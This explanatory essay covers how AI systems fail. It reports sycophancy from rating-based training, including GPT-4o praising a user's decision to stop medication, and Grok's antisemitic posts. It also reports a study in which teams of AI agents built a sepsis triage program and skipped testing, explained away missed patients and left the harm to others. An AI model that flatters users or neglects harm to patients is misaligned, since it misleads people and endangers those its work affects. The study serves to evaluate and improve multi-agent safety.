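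A second stage of training adds another failing, flattery. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it to produce answers that people like, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything, including, in one widely shared exchange, a user's decision to stop taking medication. The company said it had begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had weakened a signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but other tests looked good and the company released it.

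Competition makes AI flattery harder to fix. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and ten million people would switch to whichever one flatters them more. If only one company flatters, it grows to 60 million. If both do, each stays at 50 million and everybody gets worse advice. OpenAI saw a sign of this pressure in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, whose tone was cooler. So many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce flattery on their own and call for outside rules.

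Other faults are plain mistakes by the people who build and run the system. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X. The company blamed a code change, live for sixteen hours, that had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

A fault in software also spreads differently from a fault in a person. A prejudiced judge harms only the defendants in one courtroom, while a prejudiced program would harm defendants in every courtroom that used it. But its makers could correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with judges.

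### Teams of AI agents

Some failings appear only when several agents work together. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and played them a recording in which a supposed fellow student seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. They called this diffusion of responsibility.

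Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in AI. They asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a team, one agent managed the project and split the work among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

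Nobody could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Even if everyone treated had sepsis, the total would be 27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, or $144,500, which is $1,445 per patient. To stay under $1,000, the program could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of those with sepsis.

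Teams usually chose lower safety than single agents, even though all the agents in a given run used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and small for the two weakest. It did not always grow with ability, though, and when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, about 3 points.

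The researchers had another AI read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Agents often explained the harm away or left it to someone else. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

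Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The lead restored the checking that a single agent would have done, while the document seems to have made all the agents more cautious. In separate consulting tasks, teams of an older model, Opus 4.1, wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent once they had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command.

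The comparison assumes that the single agent struck the right balance. Given two impossible goals, an agent that protected the budget was also following its instructions, though most people would consider missing half the sepsis cases worse than overspending. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the four researchers work there.

Students who ignore a seizure may be afraid of looking foolish. The agents probably neglected the whole program because each had been told to do only one part. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work uninvited could also do harm. So the way work is divided can cause this failing, even among agents that would have acted well alone.

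Human organisations have tried much the same remedy. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up too, and investigators found that NASA's safety staff had come to depend on the managers they were supposed to check.
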